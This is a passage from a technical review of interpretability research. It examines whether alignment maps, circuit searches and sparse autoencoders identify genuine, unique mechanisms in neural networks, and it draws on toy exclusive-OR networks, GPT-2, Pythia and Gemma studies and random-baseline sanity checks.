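A better test of their proposal is an experiment in the appendix to Sutter and colleagues' paper. The main experiments on language models measured IIA on new sentences, but these contained names already used to learn the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on a different set of names, even complex maps could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. For the trained model, nonlinear maps still gave perfect IIA and linear maps did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model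 had apparently learned what to do with particular names. The trained model treats new names like old ones, so a map learned on one set of names can work on another.

This is good evidence for the proposal, and it suggests that we don't always have to ban nonlinear maps. It also shows that the new cases have to differ in the right way. The maps that reached 80% IIA on untrained networks in the two-pair task were also tested on new inputs, but those inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. Somebody has to choose how the new cases will differ, for example in their names, sentence structures or kinds of object. That choice is less worrying than the choice of a map, because once we have chosen the new cases, we can't adjust anything to make the network pass.

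Generalisation is less useful for deciding between algorithms that always give the same answer. The two algorithms for the three-pair task give the same answer to every new input, so the network's ordinary behaviour can't favour one over the other. Nonlinear maps for both algorithms also worked on new interventions of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues don't report a test with a different kind of input for these networks, so we don't know whether the map for the wrong algorithm would have failed it. The three-unit network suggests that it might have passed, because swapping along that network's diagonal gives the right output for every number, however different from those we used to find the diagonal.

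To choose between such algorithms, we would need to look at what the network does besides give right answers. We could look at its mistakes. If a network runs circuit $M$ and wrongly judges that a certain second pair matches, it should give the wrong answer whenever that pair appears, provided it judges the first pair correctly. Circuit $M^*$ computes its answer from all four objects at once, so its mistakes needn't follow this pattern. We could also train the network further, a possibility Geiger, Harding and Icard mention. If we taught a network a new kind of object in the second pair, using only a few different first pairs, a network that runs $M$ should handle other first pairs immediately. Neither test requires an alignment map, so an overly powerful map couldn't be the reason either test succeeds.

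## Can several explanations fit one network equally well?

Both algorithms for the three-pair task passed the intervention test on the same network, but only because the nonlinear alignment maps were so powerful. Rival explanations can also pass without such maps. The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation.

An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets a given set of standards. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether only one explanation meets the usual standards in interpretability. They treat an explanation as an algorithm plus its location in the network, so two explanations conflict if they differ in either.

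### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes exclusive OR. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output neuron. They searched it in the two ways that researchers usually search larger networks.

One way to explain a network starts by locating the computation. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff, counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and checking that the neuron's value always followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it. They didn't count swapping 0 and 1 as a new reading.

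The other way starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, and not both". They looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps and required an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

| Question | Standard | What passed in one network |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the work? | No errors when run alone | 85 circuits |
| What does a given circuit compute? | Every neuron fits a logic gate | 536 readings per circuit, on average |
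| Which algorithm does the network run? | IIA of 1 | Both of the algorithms they tried |
| Where is a given algorithm? | IIA of 1 | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

The circuits and their readings alone give 45,543 explanations. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

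These are toy networks, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large one. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Two readings of one circuit

A second exclusive-OR network shows how incompatible explanations can both pass. One of its circuits has two neurons in the first hidden layer, which we call P and Q, and two in the second, R and S. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of this circuit. The cutoffs in their list imply that each neuron has three levels of activity, depending on how many inputs are 1.

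| Inputs that are 1 | P and Q | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | high | middle | middle | 0 |
| one | middle | low | high | 1 |
| both | low | high | low | 0 |

One reading puts R's cutoff between low and middle. R is then 1 whenever the two inputs are equal, and the output neuron computes NOT R. Another reading puts the cutoffs of R and S between middle and high. S is then 1 when exactly one input is 1, so S already holds the answer. The output neuron copies S and ignores R.

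Both readings fit all four possible inputs, but in one the output depends on R and in the other it depends on S. We could test which is correct by running the network on (0, 1) and overwriting R with its value from a run on (1, 1). The output should change to 0 if the output neuron computes NOT R, and stay at 1 if it copies S. The search for readings doesn't include this experiment because it covers only combinations of activations that ordinary inputs produce.

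Other readings in the list don't really conflict. If we put P's cutoff between low and middle, P is 1 unless both inputs are 1. If we put it between middle and high, P is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Méloux and colleagues count these as different gates, but both correctly summarize a neuron with three levels, just as both readings of the three-band device were correct.

Some of the algorithms are also more similar than they look. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for exclusive OR on this network, and four reached an IIA of 1. Two of those four, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons for their intermediate steps and differ only in which value of each step we call 1. An interchange intervention copies activations without labelling them 0 or 1, so it cannot favour one formula over the other.

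### Redundancy, rewording and weak tests

One possible reason that several explanations fit a network is that the network is redundant, with two routes that can each produce the behaviour. In that case both explanations are true, and a complete account would mention both routes. GPT-2, for example, has backup attention heads that stay largely inactive until someone disables the main ones.

The explanations may instead be equivalent descriptions of a single mechanism, like the two formulas above. Or the standards may be too weak to exclude explanations that a further experiment would rule out. At least one of the two readings that disagree about R and S must be an explanation of this kind.

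If a network is redundant, finding several explanations for it isn't a flaw in the method. But a method is misleading if it treats different wordings of one explanation as competing explanations, or if it accepts false ones. Méloux and colleagues don't sort their 45,543 explanations into these three groups, so we can't tell how many are a problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the class of allowed explanations when many of them fit the same observations, and using more targeted interventions when several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behavior.

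### Circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same task, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Circuit A has 1,158 connections and circuit B has 1,289, but they share only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scores the right name above the wrong one every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use.

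Their own data give some reason to doubt this. When they removed circuit A from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, which is about chance, even though all but 96 of B's connections remained. If B were an independent route, we would expect the network to keep working. B may depend on the connections it shares with A, or it may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. In either case, B's success in isolation is weak evidence that the network normally relies on it.

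A further experiment in the same paper supports this diagnosis. Chen and colleagues used a different search method and compared the circuits it found from several random starting points. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections. When it had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, the figure was 34%. The stricter standard therefore removed much of the disagreement, but far from all of it.

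Other circuits that look different may be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to continue a repeated sequence of random words. They varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections. Two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 38.5%, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the circuits specialise by frequency.

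Makou and colleagues then tested the effects of these differences. Depending on the model, connections found for only one frequency band helped with other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seems to have selected different subsets of the same underlying mechanism.

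To check whether these tests would find a single mechanism in any network, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that, depending on a cue, either copied a token from the prompt or ignored the prompt and answered from memory. The tests detected the difference between the two behaviours, which makes the result for Pythia more convincing.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found that the explanation of how GPT-2 performs the task with names can change with the analysis settings. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of the combinations produced a circuit. He used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved. Two statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time. In the most common statement, the early layers mattered most, and in the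 next most common, the late layers did.

These circuits don't seem to be different descriptions of one mechanism. Pairs of them agreed on which examples to get right barely more often than chance would predict, given their accuracy. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Many would have failed the standards that Makou and colleagues applied, let alone the zero-error standard for the toy networks. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, their statements differed 27% of the time, against 42% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about the network, but the analyst's settings still affect the conclusion.

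### Every subset of twelve neurons

The company Goodfire gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, and it answered "Scar". When researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", but removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons could serve the same function.

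He used smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question he chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases, this made the models favour the intermediate answer, "Simba", over the final one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Since 12 neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, he could test them all.

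| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preference | Of these, questions with separate subsets that each did so | Size of the smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Subsets that shared no neurons were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the *margin*, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the intermediate one. Among questions where the full group changed the preference, such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He calls this result exploratory because he chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

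We should expect such a pattern if the neurons' effects add up. Suppose that overwriting any one of six neurons reduces the margin by 1. If the margin is 1.5, any two neurons are enough to change the answer, so the six form three separate pairs. If it is 4.5, we need five of the six, and any two groups of five must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. In Yavuz's experiments the effects roughly added up, although overwriting a subset usually reduced the margin by somewhat less than the sum of the individual effects. Separate subsets are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because each may be part of one large effect that is more than big enough to change the answer.

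Yavuz also found that the method used to disable neurons can change the result. He gave another model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing them together reduced the margin between the two answers by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from a different question, which is called *resampling*, had almost no effect.

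The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5, so setting them to zero pushed them far outside their normal range. Later layers apparently rely on this nearly constant signal, but there is no sign that it carries information specific to Paris. An analyst who used only zeroing could easily have missed this, because zeroing random neurons had no effect, the chosen neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and the group also worked on new questions.

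For the two-step questions, Yavuz also chose groups by the effect of zeroing, and there zeroing and resampling gave similar results. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing reduced the typical margin by 131% and resampling by 137%. The activations of these neurons vary with the question, but overwriting the original groups with activations from an unrelated two-step question still typically removed at least 85% of the margin. Part of the effect of changing these neurons is therefore a general disruption of the right answer, so describing them simply as the "Simba" neurons would be inaccurate.

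This pilot study has one author and used at most 11 questions per model. It searched for alternatives only within the 12 chosen neurons, and mostly identified them by scores without checking the text the model would write. The exact proportions may not replicate, but the difference between zeroing and resampling reappeared on ten held-out questions.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network. Physicists can describe a system with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds when others accused it of producing illusions.

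Yavuz's two-step experiments give this reply some support. The subsets of neurons that had the largest effects on one wording of a question also had the largest effects on other wordings, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Someone could use these neurons to shift the model's answer to a reworded question without knowing whether others would also work.

But the neurons for capital cities also had similar effects on new wordings, and an analyst who concluded that they stored the capital would have made a false prediction about resampling. Rival explanations are harmless only if they agree about everything we want to predict or change. The two readings of the exclusive-OR circuit make the same predictions for every ordinary input, but they imply opposite edits to R when someone wants to change the output.

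Some uses of these explanations also require different analysts to reach the same conclusion. Mahale has in mind the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. If one competent analyst can attribute a behaviour to early layers and another to late ones, a regulator learns little from either claim.

The alternative is to require explanations to pass more tests together. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several random seeds and reporting which findings are stable. They also measure whether removing a component damages the behaviour and whether that component alone can preserve it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all the network's states and include a reason for leaving out any component. They don't think preferring simpler explanations will be enough, because there were still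 alternatives to the sparsest circuits in their experiments.

The best evidence that stricter standards help is that overlap rose from 6% to 34% when circuits had to match all of GPT-2's probabilities. Agreeing on a single setting helps less. Mahale fixed the most influential choice, the measure used to evaluate circuits, and statements still differed 59% of the time. None of these studies found a set of standards that leaves only one explanation for a language model's behaviour.

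It is better to eliminate explanations that make false predictions about interventions, and check whether the rest are rewordings of one another, than to tighten the standards until only one survives. If a network really has two routes, a test that passes only one of them misrepresents it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws a similar distinction, arguing that we can ask whether different methods converge on equivalent representations without first settling whether any of them has found the true one, and that the question of convergence is probably easier.

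## Do sparse autoencoders find the network's features or create their own?

The circuit experiments started from parts chosen in advance, such as neurons, attention heads and connections. These may be the wrong parts when representations are distributed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own parts from the activations, so the analyst has fewer choices to make. But an SAE returns a dictionary of features for any set of activations, even those of a network that has learned nothing, so we need a way to tell which features belong to the network.

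### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rely on the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that layers store features in superposition and that only a few features are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $x$ is a vector of $n$ activations, the $f_j$ are $m$ feature directions, with $m$ much larger than $n$, and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. When $n$ is large, these directions can be nearly perpendicular, so features that are active together interfere only slightly. In a layer with 2,304 units, for example, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

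An SAE tries to recover the directions and coefficients from many examples of $x$. In the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activations into a long list $z$ of numbers, called *latents*. The decoder adds up the directions in the dictionary, which are the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, in the amounts that $z$ specifies. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

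$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes most latents to zero. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents instead. A *top-k* SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. A *BatchTopK* SAE applies the limit to a batch of vectors, so some vectors can use more latents than others.

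The analyst has to fix several things before training starts. Korznikov and colleagues chose differently from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*:

| Choice | Heap and colleagues, main settings | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the dictionary | 64 for each dimension of the layer | 32 for each dimension |
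| Active latents per vector | 32 | 80 to 320 |
| Training text | 100 million tokens from RedPajama | 500 million tokens from OpenWebText |

The analyst also assumes the superposition hypothesis. If it is false, the SAE still returns a list of directions.

Makelov and colleagues point out that nobody can check the latents against the network's true features, because researchers train SAEs to find those features. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as how well the SAE reconstructs the activations and how easily someone can explain when a latent is active. A random baseline can show whether these substitutes detect anything learned.

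### Interpretable latents in random networks

Heap and colleagues tested this by randomising the network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model:

- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything;
- the trained model with every parameter replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the parameters in the same matrix;
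- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output;
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise as its input at every token, so that "dog" had a different vector each time it occurred.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them automatically. A language model read passages that activated a latent and wrote an explanation, such as "the colour black". It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

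For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs' reconstructions of the randomised networks were also closer in quality to those of the trained network than to those of the control. The scores separated trained from randomised networks better in the smallest models. But an analyst who saw only a high average score for a large model could not tell whether the model had learned anything.

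A random layer can produce interpretable latents because it preserves sparse structure that was already in the input. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of coefficients, $D$ holds the feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. If the layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, its output is

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the coefficients $z$ are the same. An SAE that recovers these coefficients will have latents that respond to the same inputs as before. Text is about as sparse as an input can be, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. As long as each token always has the same vector, even a random one, an SAE can learn a latent for it. The control removes this consistency, and the scores fall to chance.

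Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so this can't be the whole explanation. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and found that the outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. A random network may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. They do not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

Earlier comparisons had favored trained networks. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and a 2024 study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse structure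 in language input already corresponds to concepts.

The latents of trained and random networks do differ in kind. In a fully randomised copy of the largest model, one latent responds to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues measure this with the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, in the passages that activate it most, then

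$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent's entropy is zero if it responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy increases from layer to layer in trained networks, but in randomised networks it is mostly lower and doesn't grow this way.

Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. One in its sixteenth layer, which responds to numbers in addresses and formal documents, had an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. Two latents from the control had entropies of 0.56 and scores of about 0.50, because they respond to unrelated tokens. High entropy alone therefore doesn't distinguish the trained network from the control.

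Heap and colleagues offer entropy as a preliminary measure of how abstract a feature is. A latent that responded to "Stark" only when the word was a surname would have an entropy of zero, and so wouldn't count as abstract, even though the network would need the context to compute it.

These results don't show that SAEs invent features, because the latent for "Stark" tracks a pattern present in the random network's activations. That pattern comes from the text, not from training the network.

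### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the dictionary and left the network unchanged. Using two trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first had random, fixed decoder directions. The second had decoder directions that could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had random, fixed encoder directions, so training could adjust only the decoder and how strongly an input had to match a direction to activate its latent.

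They measured reconstruction by *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. For probing, they picked the latents most closely associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a linear probe only on those. Chance performance is 0.5. For causal editing, they copied the values of selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving everything else unchanged.

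The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
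| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each baseline score comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three, and the decoder that does best on probing does worst on editing.

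The baselines are also less random than they sound. Two of them have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active, so a random decoder doesn't make the scores meaningless. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Even the decoder that stays near its starting point can change considerably during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which is about 29 times the typical overlap between random directions in this layer.

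Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, and infer that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions efficiently. But a latent can be useful without pointing exactly along a feature. When they raised the required cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, explained variance was still 0.69 and the editing score 0.68. When they froze decoder directions drawn from the same uniform distribution, these fell to 0.43 and 0.56. The small changes that training made to the starting directions therefore accounted for much of the SAE's performance.

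Some of the close results come from causal editing, which is a weak measure. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to make the intended change but leave everything else alone. One restricted SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51, so similar scores there are little evidence about whether the dictionary matters.

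With three seeds per SAE, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Training seems to help, but the small differences in probing are a problem for anyone who relies on that measure. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with sentiment by chance, and a random dictionary provides a measure of how strongly, just as random labels do for ordinary probes. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

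### Data with known features

Researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right features in artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the ideal settings for this data: 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time.

When all the features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its directions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

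The four SAEs had the same data, dictionary size and target sparsity, so whether they found the features depended on how they enforced sparsity. In the second test, explained variance did not reveal when they had failed. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, the top-k SAE also came closest to the true directions. This advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where partly random top-k SAEs were competitive with the trained one.

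The artificial data may be harder than real activations because 20 features share 100 dimensions, while the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B use 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. It is also easier in that its features occur independently. The exact recovery rates are therefore a poor guide to language models, but they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features.

### Splitting, absorption and seeds

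The training objective can favour a wrong dictionary even when the right one would reconstruct the data perfectly. Suppose a layer has two feature directions, (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for "snake". The word "snake" gives (1, 1), and other words that start with S give (1, 0).

| Dictionary | Latents active on "snake" | Their sum | Latents active on "silver" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | both | 2 | one |
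| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | one | 1.41 | one |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, but training favors the second because it is sparser. Its first latent looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "snake" because the other latent now covers both facts. This is *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2025. An analyst who trusted the first latent's label would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the fact that "snake" starts with S.

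The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In a larger dictionary, one feature can split into several narrower ones, as when a "dog" feature divides into one for dogs as pets and another for dogs at work. In a smaller dictionary, features that tend to occur together can merge. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis, meaning a single correct set of parts. If two dictionary sizes give different features, the analyst needs a reason to prefer one set.

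Makelov and colleagues found an extreme case of splitting when they trained SAEs on GPT-2's activations for the task with names. The order of "Mary" and "John" has two possible values, but the SAEs tended to use many more than two latents to represent it, often with no clear interpretation. They also found that when two facts both mattered to the task and one had a slightly larger effect on the activations, the SAE tended to learn only that one. They call this *feature occlusion*. Both problems also appeared in simple artificial data.

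Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random seeds. Korznikov and colleagues' measurements suggest one reason. In one SAE they trained, explained variance reached 0.82 after 10% of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while many decoder directions still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their starting directions. Two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so dictionaries that stay close to different starting directions will tend to differ.

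The usual scores don't reveal this instability. Dictionaries with different latents can reconstruct activations equally well, and in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments explained variance differed by only about 0.001 between seeds. A feature that appears under one seed and not another may still track something real, but the evidence for it is weaker, because an equally good dictionary describes the same activations without it.

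### A curve in ten pieces

In some cases we can see both what the network contains and how the dictionary divides it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

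One study used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten of the crosscoder's features respond to the number of characters so far in a line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and for most counts two features are active at once. A reader might conclude that the network sorts lines into ten overlapping categories.

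Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The count varies continuously along the curve, which the dictionary approximates with ten directions.

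A circle shows why a sparse method would split a feature into pieces, and why the pieces need not be unique. A dictionary of ten directions spaced 36° apart around the circle is both sparse and accurate, because every point on the circle is a positive combination of just the two directions on either side of it. Turning all ten directions by 18° gives a different dictionary that is equally sparse and accurate, and nothing about the circle favours one over the other.

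The curve in Haiku has two ends, and some counts are more common than others, so the data may favour particular ways of dividing it. Gurnee and colleagues report that the same features appear in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to line width. The division of the curve is therefore less arbitrary than the division of the circle. But it still comes from a method that can describe a curve only as a set of directions. This problem would be worse for a quantity with no sparse description, such as a belief state that gives every hidden state some probability.

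The network's own operations are easier to describe in terms of the curve. An attention head compares the current count with the width of earlier lines by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset. Before the rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths have cosines of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the best-matching pairs have cosines close to 1, while a random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. Describing the same comparison in terms of features requires a long list of interactions between pairs of features, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

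They also tested whether the curve affects the model's behaviour. Deleting its subspace had a much larger effect than deleting a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token should be a line break. When they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions, the model changed its prediction of where the line should break.

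### What the features are good for

The counting study is also some of the best evidence in favour of learned features. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They later realised they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. The features led them to the right variables, which they could then study without the dictionary. A dictionary can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought of, even if it divides the network arbitrarily.

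Changing a feature often changes the model's output, and defenders of SAEs reasonably see this as evidence that features are more than a summary of the activations. But a dictionary with a random encoder also scored 0.64 on causal editing in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. A successful edit shows that the edited direction can affect the output. It shows that the dictionary found a special direction only if it works better than an edit of the same size along a random or unrelated direction.

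Makelov and colleagues set a more demanding benchmark for the task with names, a dictionary computed from labels for the two names and their order. SAEs found interpretable features for the task, but gave less control over GPT-2's answers than the labelled dictionary did. The edits changed fewer features with SAEs trained on sentences from the task than with SAEs trained on general web text. So the analyst's choice of training text affects how neatly the dictionary separates the facts that matter for the task.

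The labelled dictionary has an advantage, since people chose its features to fit the task. But if SAEs are meant to recover the variables the network uses, they should do nearly as well on a task this simple. Korznikov and colleagues cite several other disappointing results from 2025, including a comparison in which simple methods steered language models better than SAEs did, and a Google DeepMind team's report that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

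On other measures, SAEs have a clearer advantage over random dictionaries. In the later layer of Gemma-2-2B, probes on five latents reached 90% with fully trained BatchTopK SAEs and at most 83% with partly random ones. Heap and colleagues likewise say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but that the average scores don't show it.

Newer training methods, such as *Matryoshka* SAEs, try to fix known faults. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents must roughly reconstruct the input without the rest. This should make broad features less likely to split into narrow ones. In the artificial data with features of unequal frequency, they recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common. On the benchmark with correlated features, they came last of the four methods, with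 an average cosine of 0.31 between each true feature and its closest match when 20 latents were active, compared with 0.64 for top-k. These tests show that a new method needs its own comparison with random dictionaries, but not that Matryoshka SAEs are worse on language models, since the ranking of methods may depend on the kind of data.

### Controls in production models

Recent work on commercial models uses different controls. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, argues that a small part of the model's activity plays a role like that of consciously accessible thoughts in people. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts such thoughts with the unnoticed processing that adjusts our posture.

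The study doesn't learn its dictionary with an SAE. It gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer, by measuring how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the calculation starts from

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

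The average runs over positions $t$, later positions $t'$ and a thousand sample texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction per token.

This procedure has no random starting point, and its labels come from the model's vocabulary. The analyst still decides how many directions may combine to describe an activation. The paper calls this number somewhat arbitrary and usually sets it to 25 or fewer. The basic method also doesn't cover concepts that need more than one token.

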